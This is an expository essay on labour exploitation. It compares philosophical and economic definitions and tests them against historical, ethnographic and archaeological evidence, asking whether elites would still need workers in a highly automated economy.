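# Labour exploitation in history and under advanced automation

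## The question and the terms it needs

Labour exploitation means gaining from other people's work by using an advantage over them. Its forms have included slavery and serfdom, and writers have argued since antiquity about why it exists and whether it could end. In *Politics*, written about 350 BC, Aristotle described a slave as a living instrument that a household uses alongside its lifeless ones. He argued that if the lifeless instruments could do their own work, so that "the shuttle would weave and the plectrum touch the lyre" with no hand to guide them, master craftsmen would not need assistants and masters would not need slaves.

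Aristotle took the self-moving tools in the passage from legend, and he neither predicted nor hoped that they would replace slaves. A few paragraphs later, he argues that some people are slaves by nature and better off for it. In the sentence right after the passage, he also distinguishes a shuttle, which produces cloth, from a slave, who serves "action", meaning the daily business of living, much as a bed or a garment does. A loom that ran itself would replace the weaver but not the slave who serves dinner. Still, people continue to argue about the link he draws: masters keep slaves because they need work done, and that need could go away.

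Two lessons that people draw from the history of labour depend on this link. According to the continuity argument, elites have exploited workers under every technology so far and will therefore go on doing so under advanced automation. People with opposing politics have long shared its view of the past. John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, said in the 1837 speech *Slavery a Positive Good* that "there never has yet existed a wealthy and civilized society" in which one part of the community did not live on the labour of another. He used this claim to defend slavery, which he presented as a gentler and more stable version of what every rich society does. In 1848 Marx and Engels, in *The Communist Manifesto*, called the exploitation of one part of society by another a fact "common to all past ages". Calhoun expected such exploitation to continue, whereas Marx and Engels thought it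 would inevitably end.

According to the lost-dependence argument, ordinary people have had power because elites have always needed them to produce, pay taxes and fight, and a technology that ended this need would end that power too. The essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* gives examples of this power: truck drivers can strike, police can stand back while a protest topples a government, and soldiers can mutiny. Tech Policy Press' *When We Are No Longer Needed* applies the argument to the vote, describing elites who grudgingly accepted a wider franchise for the sake of growth, military strength and social peace. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing the use of AI, adopts the term "gradual disempowerment" from Kulveit and colleagues. On this view, governments respond to citizens because they need their support, and will respond much less once AI displaces people as the main driver of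 growth.

Both arguments are gloomy, but they lead to different predictions. If the continuity argument is right, most people will go on working for somebody else's gain, whereas if the lost-dependence argument is right, elites may stop wanting their work at all. People whose work nobody wants may be poor or shut out from land and food, but nobody is living off their labour.

### The economic vocabulary

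An elite is the small group that controls a society's main productive resources, its armed force, or both. In *The End Of Upward Mobility*, Milanović and Gilman (2026) treat control of the instruments of production as the central question about any society, but they also show how forecasts based on it can go wrong. In 1941 the political theorist James Burnham claimed that salaried managers were replacing capitalists as the ruling class. Managers did rise, but by becoming capitalists. Milanović and Gilman estimate that about 3% of Americans are now in the top tenth for both earnings from work and income from property, so an elite can include people who work.

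Subsistence is the minimum that people must consume to live and keep working. The surplus is what an economy produces beyond its people's subsistence and the replacement of its tools. Suppose a village harvests 1,000 sacks of grain a year, needs 700 to live on, and sets aside 150 for seed and for mending ploughs. Its surplus is 150 sacks. If a lord regularly takes more than that, his tenants will starve or his fields will fail. The size of the surplus does not determine who gets it, since the villagers might eat all of it themselves. Marx and Engels thought that employers in their day paid a bare subsistence wage, so workers kept none of the surplus.

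*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* defines labour as human mental and physical effort that produces something of value, and capital goods as things people have built for use in production, such as factories, data centres and software. "Capital" covers both these goods and the money that can pay for them. Workers hire out their labour power, which *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) describes as the capacity to work for an agreed period. The term does not refer to how powerful workers are.

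How much an employer will pay for an extra worker depends on the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output that one more worker adds when everything else stays the same. If ten weavers make 100 metres of cloth a day and eleven make 107, the eleventh weaver's marginal product is 7 metres a day, even though the average weaver makes nearly 10. An employer who knows this will pay the eleventh weaver at most the value of 7 metres of cloth a day.

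The wage also depends on each side's outside option, the best it can get without an agreement. If the weaver could earn the equivalent of 4 metres a day by farming a family plot, any wage between 4 and 7 leaves both sides better off than no deal. Bargaining power determines where the wage falls in that range. For workers, this power is the ability to get better terms by refusing, leaving or striking.

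Suppose the employer can rent a machine for 5 metres a day that does the eleventh weaver's job equally well. The highest wage the weaver can ask for drops to 5. If the rent falls to 3, no wage suits both sides, and the weaver goes back to the plot. A weaver without a plot would have to accept 3 or less, if that is enough to live on.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. The rest goes to owners of capital and land. The labour share can fall while pay rises. If national income doubles from 100 to 200 and the labour share drops from 60% to 40%, workers' income rises from 60 to 80. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) focuses on how a falling labour share affects influence. If the share shrinks greatly and nobody redistributes income, most of it goes to owners, and everyone else finds it harder to improve their position through hard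 work.

Writers disagree about whether the labour share of income has stayed constant. *AGI will not make labor worthless* describes it as constant for at least 200 years. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, cites research suggesting that earlier periods of technological progress reduced it. Both could be right if the share falls and then recovers, so a claim that it is constant should state the period it covers.

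Dependence is the extent to which an elite would lose wealth, revenue or security if ordinary people withheld work, taxes or military service. It differs from marginal product. The workshop owner would lose little if the eleventh weaver stopped work, but would have no cloth if all eleven did. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* points out that strikes get their force from the damage workers can do collectively.

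Dependence is also different from employment. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* imagines an economy in which people still have jobs as podcasters, personal chefs or boutique fitness instructors, and concludes that nothing would happen if they all went on strike.

Nor does dependence amount to power. Medieval peasants grew all the food, the same essay notes, but they were poor, illiterate and scattered, and could not act together. It compresses the point into a formula:

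Power ⇔ (Violence or Work) and Coordination

Under this formula, a group has a say in its state exactly when it can act together and can also either fight or withhold work that matters. The essay concedes that priests are an exception, since they have held power without fighting or withholding work. The formula is too neat as a theory of politics, but it separates two things that the phrase "elites need workers" tends to conflate: how much an elite stands to lose and whether anyone can organise to threaten that loss.

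The remaining distinction is between partial and high automation. Under partial automation, machines do some tasks and people do the rest, and a machine may well raise the marginal product of the person working with it. For example, a weaver who minds four power looms makes more cloth than one at a handloom. In a highly automated economy, machines can do nearly all valuable work, including making and running machines, more cheaply than people. It matters that machines can also make machines, because otherwise a weaver who lost a job to a power loom could hope for work in the loom factory. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* contrasts a tool that assists workers with an asset that does the work in their place.

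People have several times feared full automation and got partial automation. Jacobs collects examples: Charlotte Brontë wrote in 1849 of textile machinery that "threw thousands out of work", the economist David Ricardo thought that replacing labour with machines often injured workers, and in 1927 the US labour secretary, James Davis, asked whether mechanisation dispensed with workers. Jobs persisted, and mainstream social scientists came to speak of the "Luddite fallacy", after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. This record is long and fairly impressive, but all of it comes from partial automation.

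### What "invariant" can mean

Whether such a record carries over to a highly automated economy depends on what kind of regularity it is. People who reason from what has always happened treat it as an invariant, something that stays the same while other things change. The word can refer to at least three claims of very different strength.

The boldest claim is that something is true of every economy that has ever existed. Marx and Engels made such a claim at the start of the first chapter of the Communist Manifesto, where they wrote that the history of "all hitherto existing society" is the history of class struggles. A single counterexample would refute this, and in the English edition of 1888 Engels added a footnote limiting it to "all written history". Since the first edition, scholars had described village communities that held their land in common, and Engels now believed that classes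 had formed only as such communities dissolved.

The footnote narrowed a universal claim to one about every economy that left written records. Others limit the claim to agrarian states or to societies with cities. Calhoun's version covered only "wealthy and civilized" societies from the start.

Another kind of rule is conditional, meaning that exploitation follows where certain conditions hold. Aristotle's remark about the shuttle is an example, because it makes the use of servants depend on what tools can do. Marx and Engels also offered a conditional rule. They wrote that a ruling class can oppress another only while it secures that class a bare existence, and that it becomes unfit to rule once it has to feed its workers "instead of being fed" by them. They expected the rulers to fall at that point. Today's lost-dependence writers consider a similar situation, in which workers no longer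 support the elite, but expect the workers to lose.

Only a conditional rule can support a forecast about conditions that have never existed. Suppose an Athenian had inspected every household that ever made cloth and found a human weaver in each. He could not use that finding to predict whether a household with a self-moving shuttle would keep a weaver, because none of the households he inspected had one. Limiting the claim to Greek households would make it safer but no more useful, because nobody can tell in advance whether a Greek household with a self-moving shuttle still counts as the same kind of household. But suppose he had worked out that households keep weavers where shuttles need hands. He could then check whether the new shuttle needs a hand. If someone still has to thread it, he could predict that the household will keep someone to thread it.

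A rule that weavers are present where shuttles need hands can't be used to predict whether they will be present where shuttles work by themselves. Predicting that the weavers will go requires the stronger rule that households keep them *only* where shuttles need hands, which is much harder to establish. The obvious objection, which Aristotle himself raised, is that masters also wanted slaves for things that no loom does.

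The same test applies to current forecasts. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that human work will keep its value even if AI can do every task, citing the two centuries in which the labour share stayed constant. How reassuring that is depends on why the share held steady. If it was because each new machine needed people to run it, that reason would disappear in a highly automated economy, but it might survive if it was that people like to buy certain things from other people.

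The existence of exploitation and the dependence of elites are also separate claims that need separate evidence. To show exploitation, a historian has to find out who received the product of whose work, on what terms, and what advantage produced those terms. Scholars define exploitation differently, so some cases count under one definition but not another. To show dependence, the historian needs to know what elites lost, or feared losing, when people struck, refused taxes, deserted or died in large numbers.

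Either can occur without much of the other. A family living on oil income may exploit a cook it could easily do without, while a government may depend heavily on a few hundred engineers and pay them well. A rent book showing that a landlord took half of every harvest is good evidence that the tenants' work made the landlord rich, but it doesn't show whether the tenants could have used that fact against the landlord.

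## What counts as exploitation

A landlord who took half of every harvest exploited his tenants under some definitions of exploitation but not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) starts from the idea that exploiting people means taking unfair advantage of them and benefiting at their expense, which most philosophers would accept. Philosophers disagree about what makes the advantage unfair, and a few think exploitation need not be unfair.

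"At their expense" usually means that people are worse off than they would be under a fair deal. A tenant who gives up half the crop may be better off than someone with no land to farm, but most tenants would do better still under a fair deal.

An imaginary workshop with ten weavers makes the main definitions easier to compare. Each weaver makes 100 rolls of cloth a year, and 10 of those go to replace worn tools. The owner, who does no work, pays each weaver the value of 60 rolls and keeps the other 30.

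### Unpaid labour

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx called what the owner keeps surplus value, and divided it by wages to get the rate of exploitation. In the workshop this is 30/60, or 50%. The 10 rolls for tools don't count because they only replace what the weaving used up.

Marx showed that the same ratio can describe time. If the working day lasts nine hours, each weaver earns the wage in the first six and works the remaining three for the owner. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* points out that workers cannot tell from a clock when they have covered their wage, because they are paid only after the work is over. A serf who spends three days a week in the lord's fields, by contrast, knows which days are unpaid.

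The rate of exploitation differs from the rate of profit, which divides the same surplus by tools and wages together, as libcom's *The Rate of Surplus Value* (2005) explains. Here the rate of profit is 30/70, or about 43%. An owner can also raise the rate of exploitation without cutting pay. If the working day grows to ten and a half hours and the wage stays at 60, each weaver adds 105 rolls a year beyond the wear on tools. The owner keeps 45 of them, and the rate of exploitation rises to 75%.

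Marx built this account on the labour theory of value, which holds that a good's value is the amount of labour needed to make it. Most economists abandoned that theory after the 1870s. It does not easily account for the value of land, which nobody made, and it offers no good way to convert skilled work into hours of unskilled work. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued that one could build a formally identical theory with corn in place of labour. If exploitation means taking value that only labour creates, and labour is not the only source of value, the charge of exploitation seems to fail.

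The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that Marx's charge of exploitation doesn't depend on the labour theory of value. Workers may not create value, but they do make things that have value, such as cloth, and the owner takes some of them. This argument works, but governments also make workers hand over part of what they produce, some of it to support children and people too ill to work, and few people would call that exploitation. Counting unpaid hours therefore can't explain why the owner has a weaker claim to part of the product than a child who needs support.

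### Pay below marginal product

The economist A. C. Pigou developed a narrower measure in 1920, and Joan Robinson refined it in 1933. Under this measure, exploitation is the amount by which a worker's wage falls short of the worker's marginal product. In a passage that the American free-market foundation FEE quotes, Pigou placed the wage somewhere between the marginal product and what the worker could earn elsewhere, minus the cost of moving.

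Suppose that if one weaver left, the workshop's yearly output, after allowing for tools, would fall by 66 rolls rather than the full 90, because the other nine would have more tools each. The marginal product is then 66 rolls, which is 6 more than the wage, so Pigou's rate of exploitation is 6/60, or 10%. The other 24 rolls that the owner keeps count as the return on looms and tools. Marx's rate is five times as high because he included everything the owner gets without working.

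In *Exploitation*, Robinson accepted that employers' bargaining strength matters, but looked for a deeper cause of exploitation in the supply of labour. Many firms can attract an extra worker only by offering higher pay, and must then raise everybody else's pay to match. Macmillan's *Imperfect Labor Markets*, a textbook chapter, explains that such a firm stops hiring while the last worker still brings in more than the wage.

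This definition makes exploitation impossible under perfect competition. If a thousand people without property competed for each job, the wage and the marginal product might both settle just above starvation, and Pigou's rate would be zero. Whether such a labour market exploits people seems to need an argument, but the definition settles the question in advance. Defenders can reply that the rate is a technical measure of how far pay falls short of the competitive level, and that it implies nothing about whether that level is just. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves anyone who wants to judge the competitive wage itself needing another account.

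### Leaving with an equal share

The economist John Roemer focused on who owns productive assets rather than on wages. In work published in 1982, he imagined a group leaving society with an equal per-person share of those assets. In his account, the rest of society exploits the group if leaving would make the group better off and everyone else worse off, and if everyone else currently dominates the group.

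Suppose the tools were divided equally among the ten weavers and the owner, and the weavers left with their ten elevenths. Each weaver would have slightly less equipment than before and could make a little under 90 rolls a year net, instead of earning 60. The owner would have the remaining eleventh and no workers, so he would have to learn to weave, and his income would drop from 300 rolls to a little under 90.

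Roemer varied what people could take with them when they left. In one version, lords exploited serfs if the serfs would have been better off leaving with only their own labour and land. This would be true wherever the lord's protection was worth less to the serfs than the work he demanded for it. In another version, those who leave also take an equal share of society's skills.

The political theorist Jon Elster found a case that Roemer's test handles badly. Two groups, one puritan and one lazy, own equal assets and never trade. The puritans work hard only because they enjoy seeing lazy neighbours whom they believe to be damned. The lazy group avo 

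ids work because its members wrongly think that long hours make the puritans' lives grim. If the lazy group left, it would work more and grow richer, while the puritans would lose their motivation and grow poorer. Under Roemer's test, the puritans therefore seem to exploit their neighbours, though they take nothing from them.

Roemer could answer that neither group dominates the other. Requiring dominance excludes the puritans, but Roemer admitted that he had no clear account of dominance. The philosopher Will Kymlicka called the requirement ad hoc, since nothing in a theory about unequal assets explains why dominance should matter. Roemer's test is good at showing how much people lose through unequal ownership, but less good at showing what exploiters do to them.

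### Unfair bargains and domination

In a 1996 book, the political philosopher Alan Wertheimer defined a fair price as the one that would emerge in a competitive market where neither side takes special advantage of the other's ignorance or predicament. John Locke had described such a case in 1695, when he wrote that it is unjust to charge a captain whose ship is in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that usually sells for 100. In the workshop, Wertheimer's fair wage would probably be close to 66, so he and Pigou would often agree.

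But pressure does not always make a price unfair. People who leave their lunch at home will pay more for a sandwich than they otherwise would, and the seller does nothing wrong by charging them that price. One could respond by counting only pressure that results from injustice, such as the hunger of someone whose lunch was stolen. This gives the right answer about the forgotten lunch, but applying it to the weavers requires first deciding whether it is just for one person to own all the looms, which is the question that using the market price was supposed to avoid.

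The philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis argues that exploiters enrich themselves by getting other people to treat the exploiters' power over them as a reason to act. For him, the price is not the main issue. Weavers who work for the owner because he controls their only means of making a living would fit his description whether their wage was 60 or 66.

The philosopher Richard Arneson objects that a sandwich seller also profits from having something a hungry customer needs, yet selling a sandwich at the normal price wrongs nobody. A defender of Vrousalis could say that a customer with five other shops to choose from is not in the seller's power. That seems right about sandwiches, but it is less clear what to conclude about a weaver who has to work for one of five owners and can only choose which. Ferguson argues in a thesis on exploitation that a good definition needs both an unfair transaction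 and an account of what it means to take advantage of someone.

### Taking people's effort

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright worked in the Marxist tradition but rejected the labour theory of value. Wright, in *Class, Exploitation, and Economic Rents*, set three conditions for exploitation:

- Inverse welfare: the exploiters are materially better off because the exploited are worse off.
- Exclusion: this happens because the exploited lack access to certain productive resources, such as land or looms.
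- Appropriation: keeping them from these resources benefits the exploiters because it lets them take the fruits of the exploited people's effort.

The weavers' situation meets all three conditions. Wright calls a situation that meets only inverse welfare and exclusion "nonexploitative economic oppression", meaning exclusion without exploitation.

Aage Sørensen, another sociologist, saw no need for the appropriation condition. He argued that if one group gains at another's expense, their interests conflict whether or not one appropriates the other's labour. Wright agreed that both situations produce conflict but argued that the conflicts develop differently, because exploiters need the people they exploit.

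Economists object on different grounds, arguing that under perfect competition workers receive exactly what they contribute, so there is nothing left to appropriate. Wright answered that owners who live off their investments still receive cloth that other people wove, and still want the weavers to work harder than the weavers would choose to at the same wage. The dispute is partly about whether owning the looms and supplying them is a contribution in its own right, and someone who thinks it is will not find Wright's answer convincing.

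### A robot takes the job

Suppose the owner replaces all ten weavers with robots, and the weavers have no tools, no land and no other offers of work. Whether this counts as exploitation depends on the definition.

The weavers now do no unpaid labour for the owner, so Marx would find no exploitation of them. If other people had built the robots, he would look for surplus labour in the robot factory, but in a highly automated economy robots would do that work too. Pigou's measure doesn't apply because the owner pays the weavers no wage. Wertheimer would find no bargain to judge, and Vrousalis would find no act by the weavers that enriches the owner. The owner still benefits from keeping the robots to himself, so Wright's conditions of inverse welfare and exclusion still hold. His condition of appropriation no longer does, so he would count the weavers as excluded but not exploited.

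Under Roemer's original test, however, the owner is still exploiting the weavers, as long as shutting people out counts as dominating them. The weavers would be better off if they left with an equal share of the robots, and he would be worse off.

Roemer later added a condition that reverses this result. To count as an exploiter, the owner must also lose something if he leaves with only what he already owns. When he depended on weavers, he would have lost a lot, because nobody would have worked his looms, but with robots he would lose nothing. So in the amended theory, whether he is an exploiter depends on whether he needs the weavers, which is close to Wright's appropriation condition.

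### Five other cases

The table applies the definitions to five people, using Roemer's test without the later condition.

| Case | Unpaid surplus labour | Pay below marginal product | Better off leaving with a fair share | Unfair bargain or domination | Effort taken through exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave | Yes | Yes, if the slave's keep costs less than the slave produces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
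| Serf | Yes | Yes, if land and protection are worth less than the work owed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Well-paid engineer | Yes, if the employer profits from the work | Only if pay falls short | Depends on what the engineer owns | Usually no | Yes, but high pay offsets some of it |
| Unpaid worker in the household | Not in Marx's strict sense | No wage to compare | Often | Depends on who holds power at home | Depends on who owns the home and income |
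| Unemployed person without property | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Slavery and serfdom are clear cases of exploitation. *The People's Marx*, Deville's abridgement of *Capital*, treats slavery and wage labour as forms of exploitation that differ only in how the surplus labour is extracted. Pigou's measure, unlike the others, can fail to count slavery as exploitation. If a slave farms land so poor that the slave's food costs more than the crop is worth, the measure shows no exploitation, even though the master still forces the slave to work.

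The engineer is harder to classify. Employers often cannot see how hard people are working, so some pay more than they need to fill the job, which makes dismissal a serious threat. Under Sørensen's definition, workers who receive this premium are exploiters. Wright thinks the premium makes them less exploited, since they get it through their ability to resist. In the version of Roemer's test that also shares out skills, the engineer might lose by leaving and so count as an exploiter. The engineer could therefore be both well paid and exploited.

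Unpaid work at home barely appears in accounts built around wages. A woman who cooks and raises children without pay earns no wage, so Marx's ratio, which divides by the wage, can't be calculated for her work. Some feminist philosophers nevertheless argue that traditional marriage is exploitative because it takes advantage of inequality between men and women. Wright's conditions can help explain why. If the husband owns the house and controls the money, and his comfort depends on her work, all three may hold. If they own everything jointly and either could leave on equal terms, the exclusion condition is not met. This may be one of the oldest kinds of exploitation, but historians who count only wages and rents will miss it.

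Wright suggests asking what would happen if the unemployed disappeared. Low-paid workers would probably gain from less competition for their jobs, so they are not exploiting the unemployed. Employers, however, might lose. Peschanski's *Exploitation and Oppression in Erik Olin Wright's Social Theory* (2012) revives Marx's idea of an "industrial reserve army", a pool of unemployed people whom employers can use to threaten their staff with replacement. Owners can thus benefit from people they never employ, but only while they employ somebody. Even Marx thought that some paupers, such as workers crippled by industrial accidents, were of no use to capital.

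Wright also repeats a remark often attributed to Robinson, that for workers under capitalism the one thing worse than being exploited is not being exploited. The remark makes sense under Wright's definition, which separates living off people's work from gaining by shutting them out, but little sense if exploitation means bad treatment in general. The distinction makes his definition the most useful one for asking what happens when elites stop needing workers, even for readers who do not share his politics.

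### Settlers who wanted labour and settlers who wanted land

Wright's main evidence in *Foundations of a Neo-Marxist Class Analysis* that the distinction matters is a comparison of European settlers in South Africa and North America. In both places, settlers grew richer by keeping indigenous people off the land. In South Africa they also relied on indigenous people's labour, at first as tenant farmers and farm workers and later as miners. Wright argues that settlers in North America generally did not, and so could respond with genocide when Native Americans resisted the loss of their land.

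He illustrates this with the nineteenth-century saying that "the only good Indian is a dead Indian." Nobody says that about workers or slaves, because the people who exploit them need their labour. An employer might think that the only good worker is an obedient one, but he still needs that worker alive.

Exploited workers have some power because the exploiter needs their effort and they control it. An owner can seize finished cloth but still needs the weaver to make it. People can work slowly, do the job badly or walk out when nobody is watching. To prevent this, owners have to pay for supervisors and punishments, and Wright regards the ability to impose such costs as a real form of power. Force also tends to produce grudging work, so exploiters have a reason to make concessions to win consent, for example by offering promotion or by spreading beliefs that take some account of workers' interests.

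Oppressors who do not need people's labour lack this reason for restraint. Wright expects them to put little effort into winning those people over. Their propaganda will aim to calm the consciences of their own side, as the saying about dead Indians did among white settlers. In an earlier book, which Peschanski quotes, Wright called genocide "always a potential strategy" for such oppressors. Wright claims only that one obstacle to mass killing is missing. Others, such as law, conscience or the cost of a war, may remain.

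Historians have shown that the geographic divide was much less clear than this. In *The Other Slavery* (2016), Andrés Reséndez estimated that 2.5 to 5 million indigenous people were enslaved in the Americas from the time of Columbus to 1900. Most were in Spanish and Portuguese territory, which Wright's comparison leaves out, but English colonists in Carolina also ran a large trade in Native captives. In the Andes, the Spanish made villages send about a seventh of their adult men at a time to work in the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mines of Huancavelica.

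California is the most awkward case for Wright, because settlers there used Native people's labour while also killing them in large numbers. An 1850 state law let settlers take custody of Native children and buy the labour of Native adults convicted of vagrancy. In *An American Genocide* (2016), Benjamin Madley describes how militias hunted Native Californians during the same years, with funding from the state and later from the federal government. The Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 by the early 1870s, though disease and hunger also caused many of the deaths.

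South Africa is also hard to classify. In *The Anatomy of a South African Genocide* (2010), Mohamed Adhikari describes how settler commandos in the eighteenth-century Cape destroyed the societies of the San, who lived mainly by hunting and gathering. The commandos killed most of the men they caught and took many women and children as forced labourers.

These cases count against a simple contrast between two countries, but they fit the mechanism behind it better. The Cape settlers wanted San land for grazing and had little use for hunters as herdsmen, so they killed the men and kept the captives they thought they could train. Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes an example from within North America. Around the Great Lakes, French traders and officials needed Native people as hunters and military allies, and negotiated with them for more than a century. That accommodation broke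 down as American settlers who wanted farmland grew strong enough to do without it. The French mostly bought furs and needed allies, so this is better evidence about dependence in general than about exploitation.

Potosí and the sugar islands of the Caribbean show a more serious gap in Wright's argument. Exploiters can need a group's labour without needing any particular member of the group alive. Caribbean planters could not have made sugar without enslaved workers, yet they worked enormous numbers of them to death, because for a long time buying another captive from Africa was cheaper than keeping people healthy and letting them raise children. How much being needed protects people depends on how hard they are to replace. As the end of the British slave trade approached, and especially after Parliament banned it in 1807, planters began doing more to keep enslaved people alive and to encourage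 births.

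## Whether every economy has contained exploitation, and how much

The sugar islands show how severe exploitation can be, but the continuity argument also depends on exploitation having occurred in every economy, or nearly every one. Calhoun made his claim only about wealthy and civilised societies, and Engels narrowed his to societies with written history. Anthropologists and archaeologists have recorded a good deal about other societies, which makes it possible to test the strongest version of the argument, that no economy has ever been free of exploitation.

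### Slavery in the Ethnographic Atlas

In the 1960s the anthropologist George Peter Murdock began publishing the Ethnographic Atlas. He and his collaborators read descriptions of more than a thousand societies and coded each one for traits such as marriage rules, crops and class system. The online database D-PLACE now hosts the Atlas, and its page *Slavery* gives the codes for 1,121 societies. Slavery was absent or nearly absent in 546 of them (49%), hereditary in 227, and present but not hereditary in 131. In the other 217, slavery was reported but the descriptions don't make clear whether it was hereditary. A separate code for timing covers 1,120 societies, of which 535 had never practised slavery, 303 had ended it, and 282 still practised it when the observer described them.

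Slavery has therefore been common but not universal. The 49% is a share of societies, not of people, because each society counts once regardless of its size. The Atlas also has far more entries for native North America and Africa than for Europe, and many entries are not independent, because neighbouring peoples copied each other's customs or descended from the same ancestors. Many of the descriptions date from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when colonial governments had already banned slavery in many places. An observer who arrived forty years after a ban had to rely on what older people remembered and were willing to say, so some of the 535 had probably kept slaves at some point.

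Even a perfect count of the societies with slavery would not show how many lacked exploitation. Murdock's team coded slavery separately from class and caste, so a kingdom with serfs and landless tenants but no slaves gets the same slavery code as a band of foragers with none of these. Unpaid household work does not affect the code. The Atlas shows that not every society has had slaves, but few people claim otherwise.

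### Foragers who share and foragers who kept slaves

The best candidates for an economy without exploitation are some small hunter-gatherer groups. Lee, in *Power and Property in Twenty-First Century Foragers*, credits the anthropologist James Woodburn with the most useful distinction among them. In what Woodburn called immediate-return societies, people eat their food on the day they get it or soon after, while in delayed-return societies they may store it for months or years. Stored food can be owned, and its owners can keep others away from it.

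Immediate-return foragers mostly lived in mobile bands of 20 to 50 people, and groups of kin owned the land rather than individuals. A leader could persuade but not command, and people who disliked him moved to another band. People maintained equality by using gossip and ridicule against anyone who tried to rise above the rest. Lee experienced this among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, who relentlessly criticised the ox he had provided for a Christmas feast to win their favour.

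Wright's exclusion condition is not met in such a band, at least among the men, because a hunter who can walk to the game and make his own bow does not need to work for anyone to eat. Sharing meat is also hard to call exploitation, even though a good hunter who feeds a poor one performs surplus labour by Marx's arithmetic. The poor hunter has no advantage over the good one, who will probably eat other people's meat when he is ill or unlucky.

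Relations between men and women are a harder case. Lee thinks women in these societies have had more freedom and more say than women in most others, but he also notes reports of wife-beating and rape from northern Alaska and northern Australia. If a man can use violence to make his wife gather and cook for him, most of the definitions of exploitation would cover her work.

Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, argue that no human society has achieved equality in every area of life. They found that supposedly egalitarian groups are often unequal in seven respects:

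- physical and other personal abilities
- social connections
- leadership
- gender
- age and knowledge
- possessions and rights to land
- reproduction

Not all of these inequalities involve exploitation. A hunter does not live off anyone merely by being strong and having many friends. Inequality between old and young is harder to classify. In some forager groups a young man hunts for his wife's parents for years after the marriage. This is surplus labour, but he may receive the same service from a son-in-law if he lives long enough. A woman whose husband lives off her work does not later get to take his position.

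Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden suggest calling a society egalitarian when most of its members can secure their own resources, status and autonomy, even if the results are unequal. This definition is more useful for studying exploitation than one based on equal outcomes, because people who can feed themselves without anyone's permission are hard to exploit.

It also changes the explanation of why these groups share. Many anthropologists and economists have thought that people share because they want fairness. Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025), in *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, tested this with 117 adults from the Hadza, a people in Tanzania many of whom still hunt and gather. According to Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*, the researchers visited 11 camps in 2019. Each participant privately divided tokens representing food between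 themselves and another member of the camp. Participants started with more than the other person in one condition and less in the other. Earlier experiments only let people give, but here they could also take.

Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer 'Egalitarianism' Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026) reports that when participants began with more than the other person, 40.9% gave some away and 30% took even more. When they began with less, 58.8% took from the other person, and many of them took more than they needed to equalise the shares. The most common choice overall was to take everything. Men and younger people were more likely to share when they began with more.

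Stibbard-Hawkes interprets the results as evidence for "demand sharing", in which people give because others ask, argue and insult them until they do. The experiment can't show this directly, because it removed the people who would ask. Some participants may also have enjoyed a rare chance to keep food without a quarrel. But the results count against the idea that the Hadza share because they are unusually selfless. If ordinary self-interest produces near-equality in a camp where nobody can hoard meat in peace, it might produce a quite different distribution where people can hoard. Stibbard-Hawkes found a hint of this among the Hadza, who view sharing cash or grain differently from sharing meat.

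It is uncertain how closely such groups resemble prehistoric foragers. Lee describes the groups of the 1960s as having only "a degree of autonomy", and since then states and markets have absorbed nearly all of them. Farmers had also taken much of the best land long before anthropologists arrived. Foragers who lived beside rich fisheries may have been much more common in the past, and the ones that Europeans met there were often far from egalitarian.

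The peoples of the Pacific Northwest Coast of North America ate only wild food, above all salmon, which they dried and stored for the winter. They lived in large, fairly settled villages with chiefs, commoners and slaves. Most of the slaves were captives from raids or the descendants of captives, and they hauled water and firewood and helped to process fish. Estimates of the share of slaves in some communities run as high as a quarter of the population. Lee mentions that the Calusa of Florida also had chiefs and slaves without depending on farming. So people do not need agriculture to exploit each other, and Woodburn's distinction between eating food at once and storing it is a better guide to which societies kept slaves than the distinction between foragers and farmers.

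### House sizes over ten thousand years

Archaeologists can study inequality in past societies by measuring houses. *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies* (Kohler et al., 2025) compares more than 47,000 residences at over 1,100 sites, covering more than 10,000 years. It calculates a Gini coefficient for each site, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everybody has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything.

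The Gini coefficient for house size is the average difference in size between two randomly chosen houses, divided by twice the average size. A village with five houses of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 square metres has a Gini of 0.2. If four of the houses were 20 square metres and the fifth were 120, the average would still be 40, but the Gini would be 0.4.

Kohler and colleagues found that lasting inequality typically appeared more than a thousand years after people in a region began to grow crops. Settlements that were not part of a hierarchy, in which larger places ranked above smaller ones, stayed relatively equal even long after that. The evidence from houses therefore suggests that farming alone was not enough to divide villages into rich and poor.

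In a companion study, *Labor, land, and the global dynamics of economic inequality*, Bogaard, Cruz and colleagues (2025) asked what made the difference. They sorted sites by which factor was scarce. In a labour-limited economy, land is plentiful and a household's harvest depends on how many workers it has. In a land-limited economy, land or some other kind of wealth that parents can leave to their children is scarce. The researchers classified the sites using plant remains, animal bones, terraces and irrigation works, written records, and descriptions of later peoples. Their comparison of houses included only sites with at least five residences from the same period.

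The average Gini was 0.239 at the 734 labour-limited sites and 0.394 at the 442 land-limited ones. This is roughly the difference between the two villages in the example above, one with a gradual range of house sizes and the other with one house six times the size of the rest. A set of 181 sites with evidence of storage space showed the same pattern.

The land-limited average was higher in every region, but some regional comparisons are weak. North America has 276 labour-limited sites and only 2 land-limited ones, while Mesoamerica has 154 land-limited sites and only 1 labour-limited one. Europe has nearly equal numbers of both, and the gap there was smaller, with averages of 0.237 for labour-limited sites and 0.349 for land-limited ones. The two groups also overlap considerably, so nobody could tell from a village's houses alone which kind of economy it had.

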